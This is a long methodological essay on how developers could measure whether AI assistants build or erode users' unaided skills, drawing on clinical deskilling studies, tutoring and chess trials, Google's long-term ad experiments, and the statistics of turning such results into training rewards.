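In the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, the unaided detection rate instead fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study covered the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. Once the AI arrived, the doctors had it on some days and not on others, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* All 19 doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies each.

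*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists three other possible explanations: a trend over time, the season and a change in the mix of patients. The mix could easily matter. In Norwegian data, doctors found polyps in 56 percent of patients who came for surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30 percent of those who came because of symptoms. If a tenth of patients moved from the surveillance group to the symptom group, the detection rate would fall by 2.7 points with no change in skill. The Polish result held after adjustment for recorded differences (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89), but doctors may choose which patients to see on the days with AI for reasons that nobody records.

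The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. It measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
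|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill. But the interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so it includes most of the Polish decline.

The trial also had no comparison group. The inexperienced doctors might have improved with practice over the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases, so a flat result could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant link between time in the study and detection, which makes a hidden loss less likely. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so that group's result depends heavily on the other four.

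Neither study settles the question. A better one would randomly choose which doctors get the AI and for how long. The two studies may also have measured different things. The Norwegian doctors worked without the AI for a whole phase after it was removed, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with it and days without.

### A sudden outage and settled competence

Someone who loses an assistant for a day still has habits and plans that depend on it. Oh and colleagues asked 10 frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to work for four days without language models and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study was over. Others sent emails in worse English than usual, or underestimated how long work would take. Oh and colleagues argue that these gaps reflect work organised around AI and should not be treated as lost skill. But all the participants said that AI had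 held back their skills, and a junior developer said he was unable to catch a bug. These are the impressions of 10 people chosen for their dependence on AI, so they can't show how much of the difficulty was habit.

Habit could explain much of a poor result on the first day without the assistant. Suppose the programmer scores 50 on the day her assistant disappears and 58 after two weeks of working alone, but would have scored 60 if she had never had it. Testing her during an outage would show a loss of 10 points, of which only 2 remain once she has readjusted. She may also relearn some things in those two weeks, so the later score may overstate what she knew on the first day.

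An outage can also make her look more competent than she is. If she can fix 60 of every 100 bugs alone and postpones half of the other 40 until the assistant returns, she will fix 60 of the 80 she attempts, or 75 percent. The support agents were less able to postpone work because their customers were waiting.

Which measure to use depends on the decision. A hospital whose AI might fail in the middle of a procedure needs to know how doctors perform in the first hour without it. An employer deciding whether beginners should train with an assistant needs the settled score. A study that withdraws the assistant can obtain both by testing a random half of the group on the first day and the other half two weeks later, so that nobody gets practice from an earlier test.

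## Comparing two assistant versions and testing both groups unaided

A developer that is training an assistant has usually already decided to release one, and only has to choose which. It may want to know whether version B, which offers the programmer a hint before it offers code, would leave her more competent than version A. It could estimate the access effect of each version and subtract:

[Y(6, B) − Y(6, N)] − [Y(6, A) − Y(6, N)] = Y(6, B) − Y(6, A).

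The developer can give version A to a random half of its users and version B to the other half, then test both groups unaided at month six. A third group that goes without an assistant would add cost but wouldn't help in choosing between A and B, because the score a user would have gotten if she had gone without one cancels out when the developer compares the two versions' effects.

Comparing two versions avoids most of the problems with holdouts, because nobody has to give up help. Use of rival assistants still dilutes the result. If a programmer does 40 percent of her AI-assisted work with a competitor's product, the version she is assigned affects only the other 60 percent, and an effect of 0.1 SD shrinks to about 0.06 SD.

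In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI says it plans to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it has learned what works best "through iteration and student feedback". That feedback comes from students working with the assistant, and OpenAI's own trial compared study mode with no AI rather than with the main model. To decide whether to make the change, OpenAI needs to compare students using the main model with and without the new behaviour, then test both groups unaided.

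However, a version experiment doesn't compare either version with having no assistant. In the invented scores from the first section, B beats A by 3 points but is still 3 points worse than no assistant. A developer could run ten such experiments, adopt the winner each time, and end up with a version that is better than the first but still worse than no assistant. An occasional holdout would provide the missing comparison. If a holdout puts A's access effect at −6 and a version experiment puts B 3 points ahead of A, then B's access effect is about −3, provided the two studies used similar people and tests.

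### Trials that compared forms of help

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two versions of an AI assistant with each other and with no AI. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the course, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a lesson with the whole class. Each classroom then practised under a randomly assigned condition, according to The Hechinger Report: GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT; GPT Tutor, which had prompts designed to protect learning; or no AI. Afterwards, all the pupils took an exam without help.

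| Group | Practice grade (no AI = 100) | Exam grade (no AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Pupils with GPT Tutor scored about 20 percent higher on the exam than pupils with GPT Base, a large difference between versions. But *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working-paper version of the study, reports that they gained nothing over pupils with no AI. Without that third group, GPT Tutor would have looked like a clear success. The practice grades ranked the two chatbots correctly but were a very misleading guide to how either compared with no AI.

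It is unclear why GPT Tutor did not help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pupils may have lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers. GPT Tutor's prompts also drew on advice from teachers, so the trial can't show how much of the difference between the chatbots came from withholding answers. The trial covered only six hours of practice.

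Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani ran a longer trial, giving 216 chess-club members a training app for 12 weeks. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played against an engine set to their level and received an alert when a position contained an important opportunity, without being shown the move. After the player moved, the app either confirmed that the move was best or showed and explained the best one. The only difference between the two versions was a button, given to a randomly chosen group, that revealed the best move at any time.

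Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with the button improved by 30 percent and players without it by 64 percent. If both groups started at the same level, the button group ended about 21 percent lower (1.30/1.64 = 0.79). Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the difference remained in tests weeks after the training ended.

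A developer who compared the two versions by aided play would have chosen the wrong one, because the button group did better in training games and the other group only caught up over time. Button use also rose from about 5 requests per game in the first week to 11 in the twelfth, so a one-week trial would have missed the heaviest use.

Players with the button completed 24 percent fewer training games. If gains were proportional to games played, this alone would cut the 64 percent gain to about 49 percent, accounting for 15 of the 34 points between the groups. The rest would come from learning less per game. This split doesn't matter when choosing a version, because a version that makes people practise less is also worse.

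Even the version with the button may have been better than no training. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that players on the app improved more than students who had not taken part. But that comparison was not randomized, and people who sign up for 12 weeks of training are probably more motivated. The trial is therefore good evidence about the difference between the two versions, but weak evidence about the effect of having access to the app at all.

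These two trials are not enough to conclude that developers should restrict help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected students to learn more with restricted access but found the opposite. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text. One group had only the text, one had an AI tutor throughout, and one got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone. On a test immediately afterwards, without text or tutor, students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 SD higher than the text-only group. Students who had to read first scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, which was not statistically significant.

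The difference between the two tutor groups was 0.21 SD (p = 0.066). This is weak evidence, and the test came minutes after the studying. But Fischer and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction before collecting data, so they are unlikely to have been looking for this result. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long prompts as soon as they could, while the others gradually worked the tutor into their reading. Delaying help may be less useful when the task is to understand a text than when it is to find a move or solve an equation.

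The trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues is the largest of the group, with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. When pupils logged in to a mathematics platform, it randomly assigned them an AI tutor or none. It also randomly assigned some of them a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. A week later, the pupils took a short test.

The mastery rule raised the share of pupils who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points, but on its own it produced no clear gain a week later. Among pupils under the rule, those with the AI tutor completed fewer questions in the first exercise than those without it, but scored about 3 points higher on the later question about that exercise, a marginally significant gain. If the four combinations of tutor and rule were equally large, each had about 1,500 pupils, and the difference between two groups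 on a single right-or-wrong question would have a standard error of up to 1.8 points. A sample of 6,000 pupils is therefore small for detecting a 3-point effect with one test question per exercise.

Each pupil in the trial practised one of two topics and took questions on both. Pupils with the tutor did no better on the matching question about the topic they had not practised, so the gain is probably not due to the AI group having stronger pupils.

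Another trial, in a five-month Python course, changed only the order of the problems. One group worked through a fixed sequence and the other through a sequence adapted to each student. Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* reports that the adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher on the exam, and equates this with six to nine months of additional learning. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", which seems fair because the estimated gain is longer than the course itself.

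A developer should therefore probably plan for version effects of 0.05 to 0.2 SD, positive or negative depending on the task, and should not rely on measures taken during practice to determine the direction.

### Google's post-period

Google's advertising team faced a similar problem more than a decade ago. Showing more ads may bring in more money today, but users may learn to ignore ads over the following months. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang summarise the designs they published in 2015 for measuring this slow change.

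Running an ordinary experiment for longer was not enough to measure the slow change in users. The immediate effect of version B varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and even small variations can hide the slow change. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment's design.

| Part of the design | What Google did | Equivalent for an assistant | What it measures |
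|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-period | Both groups get A | Everyone uses A for two weeks | Whether the groups started out alike |
| Treatment period | One group gets A, the other B, for about three months | The same, for six months | The immediate effect and the change in users, mixed together |
| Post-period | Both groups get the same version | The same, for three months | Habits left by earlier exposure |
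| Daily group | Each day, a fresh random sample of A's users gets B for that day | The same | Habits while they are forming |

Both groups get the same version in the post-period, so any remaining difference between them must come from the versions they had before.

With a post-period alone, the developer learns nothing until the treatment ends, so Google added the daily group. On a given day, users who have had B for weeks and users who have it for only that day both see B, and differ only in what they saw earlier. Comparing the two groups every day shows the change as it happens. In tests of ten changes to Google's ad system, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, at the same rate for each change.

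Microsoft has used a method that needs no extra group. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes how the company's analysts look for user learning over each user's own time in an experiment, and usually recommend a longer run if they find it. However, a seasonal change in B's immediate effect could be mistaken for a change in users, which is the problem that led Google to use the post-period.

If the outcome comes from an assistant's logs, all of these designs measure habits. Suppose both groups return to version A after six months, and B's former users now ask for finished code in 40 percent of their messages, compared with 50 percent for the others. B has changed how they work, but they may have become better programmers or may have got used to asking in smaller steps. Success rates would not show which explanation is right either, because most differences in unaided skill disappear when people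 use a good assistant.

Measuring competence requires an unaided test, which partly replaces a post-period. The assistant is off for the twenty-minute test, so both groups face identical conditions, as they would in a very short post-period. Three months with both groups on the same version would add evidence on whether the difference between them lasts. But if everyone moves to B and the difference falls from 0.10 SD at month six to 0.04 SD at month nine, B's first users may have lost their advantage or A's former users may have caught up. The developer can learn more by splitting each group at month six and assigning half to A and half to B. Comparing the two halves that end on A, and then the two that end on B, shows whether the early advantage lasts under each version.

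A study of competence doesn't need the daily group, because users of A and B can take an unaided test on any day without switching versions. To follow a learning curve, the developer can invite a new random sample from each group to take the test every week. Each person takes the test only once, so practice doesn't distort the curve, but each week's estimate will be noisy.

### Personalisation and memory

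Google's daily comparison assumes that past exposure has changed only the user. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that the comparison is biased when the system also adapts to the user. A recommender with three months of data on someone's use of version B will show her different things from one with three months of data on her use of version A, even if both run version B today. The two groups then no longer get the same treatment, so the difference between them mixes changes in the users with changes in the system.

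This problem is especially strong for assistants with memory. After a programmer has used B for six months, its stored notes might include that she likes to try things herself and already understands list comprehensions. If another programmer uses A for six months and then B for one day, B starts with the notes from A, perhaps that she wants complete functions without comments. The two programmers will get different answers and then behave differently. The post-period has the same flaw because the notes remain after users move to a common version.

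Munro and colleagues propose designs that intervene in the personalisation too. A developer could switch memory off that day for a random half of each group. If the long-standing B users ask for finished code 10 percentage points less often than the one-day users with memory on, and 6 points less often with it off, then about 6 points come from the users and the other 4 depend on the notes. If losing the notes annoys one group more than the other, the 6 points will include part of that reaction.

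An unaided test avoids this bias because the programmer can't use the assistant or its notes. Memory may still have influenced how much the programmer learned over the six months, but that influence is part of the version effect if the developer intends to release B with memory.

### A plan for an effect of 0.1 SD

A version effect of 0.1 SD is small for one person but could matter a good deal across millions of users. With a five-item test whose reliability is 0.5, the earlier rule gives

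16 / (0.1² × 0.5) = 3,200 completed tests per group.

If 20 percent of invited people take the test, the developer has to invite 3,200 / 0.2 = 16,000 people per group, or 32,000 in all. The 6,400 tests take about 2,100 hours of users' time at twenty minutes each, and they cost $64,000 at $10 each, which a company with millions of users can afford.

The cheap plan's weak point is its 20 percent response rate. An effect of 0.1 SD in skill appears as only 0.07 SD in scores on such a noisy test. If 20 percent of one group and 19 percent of the other respond, that gap could shift the difference in scores by up to 0.11 SD under Lee's bounds, which is more than the whole effect. Inviting about 3,560 people per group and working hard enough to test 90 percent of them would give the same 3,200 scores per group, and a one-point gap in response could then shift the difference by only 0.03 SD. This plan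 would cost $640,000 at $100 per test, but it is probably still better, because the cheap plan can't support much of a conclusion if response rates differ at all.

Before assigning versions, the developer should decide who is eligible, for example people who asked about Python on at least ten days in the previous month. Including people who hardly use the assistant would dilute the effect.

Giving everyone a baseline test would require fewer people but more tests. If skill barely changed over the six months, scores on the two tests would have a correlation of about 0.5, and adjusting for the first would reduce the number of people needed from 3,200 to 2,400 per group. But those 2,400 would take 4,800 tests. A baseline is worth the money mainly if the developer wants to study beginners and experts separately, since the effects on them may well differ. In a three-month experiment with practising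 patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, which Yao cites, AI improved the quality of drafts, but only the senior lawyers later outperformed the control group on a task without AI. With 3,200 tests per group, half of them from beginners, the study could reliably detect a difference between the effects on beginners and experts only if it were at least about 0.2 SD.

Coworkers who have different versions may share the assistant's replies, so an employer might prefer to assign whole teams, as Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classrooms. Teammates' scores tend to be similar, so each person tested adds less information. If m people per team take the test and the correlation between teammates' scores is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten people per team and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the required sample to about 6,100 tests per group.

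The models will also change during the study. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that long-term effects of ChatGPT can't be studied because "the models themselves keep changing", and that this was one reason for choosing chess. Outside researchers have this problem. A developer could avoid it by freezing two models for six months, but users would be stuck with old ones. A better design defines A and B as response rules, such as "offer a hint first", and applies them to whichever model is current. The result is then the rule's average effect across the models used in those six months.

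**Follow-up dates.** The best time to test depends on how fast the effect builds up, which nobody knows for skills. Suppose it followed an exponential curve like those at Google. If it reached half its final size in two months, a test at month three would capture 65 percent of it and a test at month six 88 percent. If it took six months to reach half, the figures would be 29 and 50 percent. Month six is a reasonable date for the main test, with smaller or later tests around it.

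| Month | Version in use | Invited per group | Tests per group | Effect it can reliably detect | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A or B | 4,000 | 800 | 0.2 SD | To catch serious harm |
| 6 | A or B | 16,000 | 3,200 | 0.1 SD | Main result |
| 9 | The same for everyone | 16,000 | 3,200 | 0.1 SD | To see whether the difference lasts |

These invitations are planned for a 20 percent response rate and go to different people each time, so that nobody has practised. Schools could follow people for much longer with little extra work, because pupils take exams anyway. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a working paper based on 30 months of data from 26,811 Chinese pupils, although it concerns AI use rather than the choice between versions.

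**Stopping rules.** Each extra look at the results adds another chance of a false alarm. If the developer could declare a winner at either month three or month six, using the usual 5 percent threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95², or almost 10 percent. The developer can avoid this by using the month-three results only to stop for harm, at a much stricter threshold such as p < 0.001. With 800 tests per group, B's users would have to trail by about 0.23 SD. The developer should not stop early for a benefit, because the question is whether the benefit lasts.

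The developer also has to decide in advance what it will do if B looks bad in the logs. People who get hints when they want code may give lower ratings or use the assistant less, and a product team watching those numbers will want to end the experiment early. In the chess trial, the version that taught more looked worse in training games at first. A written rule to stop only if weekly use falls by, say, 10 percent would protect the business without ending the study over every dip.

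An unaided test is research on people and needs their consent, even though companies routinely vary their products under their general terms. The developer can ask before it assigns versions or when it invites people to take the test. Asking before assignment leads to fewer refusals later, but people who know a test is coming may study for it, and the results apply only to those who agreed. In either case, the developer should tell people that the versions differ in how they help, that the study measures what they can do alone, and that their employer or school will not see their scores. It doesn't need to tell them which version they have. People should be able to leave the study and switch versions at any time, and the analysis can still count them in their original group if they agree to take the test.

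### Randomising single replies

A developer can get more than one comparison from six months of use by running a *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises each decision instead of each person. Health researchers use this design to test prompts from phone apps. Here, each time the programmer asks for code, a coin flip determines whether she gets a hint or a finished function. At ten requests a day for 125 days, she contributes 1,250 randomised replies. Because each reply is compared with other replies to the same person, differences between people cancel out.

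The editor could measure short-run effects well by holding back its suggestions for ten minutes after some replies and recording whether the user completes the next step alone. The same method could show when a hint is useful. Poulidis reports that the losses in the chess trial came from requests on problems that were challenging but feasible for the player, and that requests on trivial or very hard problems did little harm. But players chose when to press the help button, so randomly disabling it in easy, medium and hard positions would test the claim directly, at least for performance in the next few positions.

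Choosing between hints and finished code by coin flip each time is a very poor way to measure effects that accumulate. After 1,250 flips, nearly everyone has had about half of each. The share of hints varies between people with a standard deviation of only √(0.25/1,250), or 1.4 percentage points, so people's histories barely differ. The number of people needed to estimate the effect of all hints against no hints grows in proportion to the number of flips per person, so the plan above would need 8 million tests instead of 6,400.

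The developer also can't add up 1,250 short-run effects to find the long-run effect. A hint may help the programmer with the next bug, but the effect of a hint in month five depends on the hundreds of replies before it. She may also learn that the coin is fair and repeat each request until she gets the code, which she could not do if she always got hints.

The two designs can share one experiment. The developer gives each person in one group a 90 percent chance of getting hints on any request, and each person in the other group a 10 percent chance. Comparing the same person's requests with and without hints measures short-run effects, and comparing the groups on an unaided test at month six measures the accumulated effect. The groups' rates of hints then differ by 80 percentage points instead of 100, which raises the number of tests needed from 3,200 to 3,200 / 0.8² = 5,000 per group.

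## From study results to training labels

Suppose the trial has gone to plan, and at month six version B's users score 0.1 SD higher on the unaided test than version A's. The developer now has 6,400 test scores and six months of logs for the people who took the test. To use these data to train a model, the developer needs to assign numbers to things the model did. A *multi-session label* is a number assigned to a user's whole series of sessions or to an assistant version.

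### What a label can describe

Training software mostly scores single replies, but the trial randomised versions of the assistant. Its evidence is therefore strongest for labels that describe a whole version, and gets weaker as the label describes a smaller unit, such as a single reply.

| Label attached to | What the developer can randomise | What the experiment identifies |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant version | Who gets which version | The version's average effect, overall and in large subgroups |
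| A user's history | Who gets which version, but not what people ask | The average effect on people like her |
| A conversation | How often the assistant behaves in some way, such as asking what the user has tried | The average effect of more such conversations |
| A single reply | Hint or finished code at each request | The effect on the next few steps, but in practice not on month-six scores |

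No trial, however large, identifies the effect on one user. Suppose that under version A half of the users score 50 and half score 70, and under version B half score 53 and half score 73. B could have raised everyone's score by 3 points, or it could have raised users who would have scored 50 to 73 and lowered those who would have scored 70 to 53. A baseline test that separated these two kinds of user would show which happened, but it would still give only an average effect for each kind.

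Averages for subgroups are also imprecise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 770 pupils at ten Taipei high schools who took the five-month Python course mentioned earlier, and gives separate results for beginners. On a written exam without devices, the adaptive sequence of problems raised scores by 0.215 SD for beginners and 0.008 SD for pupils who already knew some Python. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.14 SD for the difference between these two effects, so chance could explain it, and the results are too imprecise to support labeling the sequence good for beginners and neutral for everyone else.

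### One user's score as a reward

A developer might skip the averages and reward every reply a user received with that user's test score. With an effect of 0.1 SD, each group's average lies 0.05 SD from the overall average, so assignment accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent, of the variance in users' scores. On a five-item test with a reliability of 0.5, the share falls to about 0.12 percent. If we pick one user of each version at random, the user of B will have the higher true skill 53 percent of the time.

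The effect was larger in the Taipei trial, but assignment still explained only about half a percent of the variation in exam scores. When Chung and colleagues added pupils' background, school and grade to the analysis, the share explained rose to 23 percent. A reward based on raw scores would mostly have reflected which pupils the tutor happened to get.

Rewarding each user's improvement removes lasting differences between people, but with two five-item tests the typical error in measuring one person's improvement is still 1.4 SD, 14 times the version effect. It also gives the assistant credit for improvement from other sources, such as an evening class. Spreading the reward over individual replies makes the signal even smaller. If the programmer received 1,250 replies and each contributed equally to the version effect of 0.1 SD, one reply contributed 0.00008 SD.

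Averaging the scores of all 3,200 users in each group reduces the noise, but it only gives the difference that the trial already reported. A model trained on individual scores will also fit patterns within the groups, where nothing was randomized. Strong programmers probably ask more precise questions and score higher on the test, so replies to precise questions would get high rewards whether or not they taught users anything.

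### Choosing among tested versions

The simplest way to train on the trial's results is to train the developer's next model to behave like version B, which won. The developer can have the model imitate B's replies, or reward it for following B's rule of offering a hint before code, and every label is then based on a randomised comparison.

Choosing between two versions also requires less precision than proving an effect. With 3,200 five-item tests per group, the estimated difference in skill has a standard error of about 0.035 SD. A version that is truly 0.1 SD better will come out ahead more than 99 times in 100, and one that is 0.03 SD better about 80 times in 100.

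But if the developer tests many versions, the winner will have won partly by luck. Among ten equally good versions tested on 3,200 people each, the top one would typically appear about 0.04 SD better than the average. The developer should therefore measure the winner's lead again with new people before relying on its size.

The drawback of choosing is that the developer learns very little from each six-month trial, but it can learn more by testing several rules at once. Suppose it has five rules, such as offering hints first or explaining the assistant's code, and switches each on or off at random for each user. Each of the 32 combinations has only about 200 tested users, but every user contributes to the estimate for every rule, so each rule's average effect is estimated about as precisely as in a trial of that rule alone. The developer could still miss combinations that work unusually well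 or badly.

### Google's fitted objective

With results from many versions, a developer could fit a model that predicts later unaided scores from features of the conversations, then reward new assistants for the predicted score. Google did something similar with advertising. Hohnhold and colleagues measured how changes to its ads altered people's later willingness to click, fitted models that predicted this slow change from ad quality, and used what they learned to define a long-run objective for the ad system.

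The work influenced how Google shows ads. In 2011, Google changed the function that determines which ads appear and in what order, so that it accounted for the long-run effect of showing an ad and gave more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

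But each data point was a whole study, usually with about three months of treatment, so a company with billions of searches had what they call "extremely small data". They warn about *overfitting*, in which a model matches the studies it was fitted to but fails on new ones. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. They found that this may not be enough with few studies and many possible features. It is also misleading if several studies tested similar changes, because the model may then be tested on a study nearly identical to one it was fitted to. They prefer interpretable models, partly because these have fewer ways to fit noise. Their models covered changes to ad quality and the number of ads, but they found the effects of page design changes much harder to predict.

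A developer of assistants would have the same problem. Even with 32,000 test scores from ten versions, it would have only ten data points for predicting the effect of an eleventh version. If it tries 20 features unrelated to learning, the best will typically have a correlation of about 0.67 with the ten results.

Splitting the 32,000 people at random into a fitting set and a test set wouldn't reveal this, because the same ten versions would appear in both. A model could pass by matching each version's style to its average score. The developer needs to leave out whole versions, along with any close relatives, and check whether the model predicts their measured effects. For example, five versions that offer hints in slightly different words should be left out together. This check is weak with few versions. A correlation of 0.6 between predicted and measured effects across ten left-out versions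 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.05 to 0.89.

The features should also be limited to aspects of the assistant's behaviour that the developer randomised, such as the rate of hints. A reward model that could read users' messages might learn the link between thinking aloud and later scores, as in the Othello study, and reward the assistant for having talkative users.

Training against the reward also pushes the assistant towards behaviour that nobody has tested. If the tested versions offered hints in 20 to 60 percent of replies and the fitted line slopes upwards, the trained assistant may offer hints in every reply. The developer should limit training to the tested range and run a new randomised trial of the trained assistant, with unaided tests, before relying on the prediction.

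### Reweighting old logs

Estimating a new version's value from existing logs, which is called *off-policy evaluation*, would be much cheaper. The basic method gives more weight to users whose assistant happened to behave as the new version would have. For each reply, the developer divides the new version's probability of giving it by the old version's. The product of these ratios over all the replies a user received is that user's weight, and the weighted average of users' test scores estimates the new version's average score.

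The method is unbiased if the developer knows the probabilities and the old version could have given every reply that the new one might give. Its problem is variance. With weights w and n users, the effective sample size is

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²),

which is n if everyone has the same weight and close to 1 if one person dominates. The weights average 1, so the effective sample is roughly n divided by their second moment, the average of w². If the random choices at different replies are independent, each reply multiplies this second moment by some factor.

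Suppose the old version gave either a hint or finished code, each with probability 0.5, and the new one would give hints 61 percent of the time. The factor is then 0.61²/0.5 + 0.39²/0.5, or about 1.05 per reply. Over 100 replies, a factor of 1.05 compounds to 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131.

| Replies per user | Second moment of the weights | Effective sample from 6,400 users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 3,900 |
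| 50 | 11.5 | 560 |
| 100 | 131 | 49 |
| 200 | 17,000 | About 1 |
| 1,250 | 3 × 10²⁶ | About 1 |

A bigger change to the assistant makes this problem worse. If the new version always gives hints, only users who happened to get hints in every reply receive any weight, and after 13 replies we would expect fewer than one such user among the 6,400. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) uses test cases of this kind, in which an episode is informative only if no reset interrupts it, so the expected number of informative episodes among n is only n times the probability of an unbroken run.

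*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this problem the "curse of horizon" and notes that it arises even where one would expect plentiful data. A developer could avoid multiplying so many ratios by modelling how each reply changes the user's state, but the relevant state is the user's unaided skill, which the logs don't contain.

Capping the largest weights reduces the variance, but it also introduces bias, as noted in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper about training language models on slightly outdated samples. Here the bias would be serious, because the capped users are the ones whose experience was most like what the new version would provide. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) keeps the problem small by evaluating one turn at a time, and does not claim to give an unbiased estimate of long-run value.

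Free text is harder to reweight than a choice between hint and code, because almost any reply can be worded in countless ways. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Even for a copy of the original model, the effective sample size was only 26 percent of the actual sample size, because the recomputed probabilities were unreliable. For other versions it could fall below 1 percent. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80 percent, but the method then ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47 percent of the time, about as well as guessing. Smoothing can't supply the kinds of reply that the old version rarely gave. Generating new replies and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked 94 percent of pairs correctly. A developer who wants month-six scores can't use this method, because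 no users have lived with the new replies for six months.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in medicine. The system chooses among 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses every four hours, but the outcome is known only at the end of the patient's stay. The language model learns only to imitate doctors, and a separate model, fitted to patients' outcomes, picks among its suggestions. An assistant could likewise draft several replies and let a predictor of later competence choose one, which would keep the assistant fairly close to its familiar behaviour. The predictor would still need the data described above, and the reported benefit in sepsis comes from old records, not from patients treated by the system.

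Reweighting can work if each user is randomized only once. Suppose the developer randomly assigns each person a rate of hints (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent) and keeps that rate fixed for six months. To estimate the effect of a 70 percent rate, the developer can use everyone assigned to it, a fifth of the sample, regardless of how many replies they received.

### Models change before the results arrive

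The Taipei researchers ran a pilot in summer 2024, taught the course from January to June 2025 and published in August 2026. They used GPT-4o to write the practice problems. By October 2026, one tutoring paper, described below, had used three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7). If a developer releases a model every two months and its study takes eight months, with six for exposure and two for recruitment and analysis, the model it studied will be about four releases old when the results arrive.

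The developer can start a new study every two months to get regular results, although each still describes the past. If the labels describe response rules, as suggested earlier, a result remains useful as long as the rule has a similar effect with the new model. The developer can test this by occasionally repeating an old comparison. The developer can also train on short-term signals that predict the long-run outcome. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach, with return visits to a recommendation platform as the long-run outcome.

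### Systems trained on later unaided performance

Very few systems have been trained on what real people could do afterwards without help. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors. Fifteen trained or otherwise optimised the tutor's way of teaching. Ten measured human learning, and only one of those measured transfer or delayed retention. (Many of the 88 did not set out to measure learning.)

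| System | What the reward measured | Learners in training | Unaided test of real people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support, 2024 | Answers to later questions without AI | 142 real people | Yes, within the same session |
| TutorRL, 2025 | Solving the tutored problem again, with the tutor's words still visible | Simulated | None reported in the later paper |
| EDUARDO, 2026 | Solving a similar problem, with the tutor's words hidden | Simulated | No |
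| Taipei problem sequencing, 2026 | Estimated mastery | Estimates based on a pilot with real students | Yes, after five months |

**Decision support.** *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) is the closest example to what the developer wants. Paid online participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, based on details such as the person's medical conditions and goals. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. The researchers first assigned these options more or less at random to 142 people. These participants also answered questions without AI before, between and after the two blocks of assisted questions.

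They then trained a policy with the reward

r = (1 − λ)p + λd,

where p is 1 if the current answer was correct, d is 1 if the person later answered a question on the same concept correctly without AI, and λ sets the balance. The later answer was credited back to each earlier piece of help on that concept. With λ = 0 the policy maximised accuracy during the task, and with λ = 1 it maximised learning.

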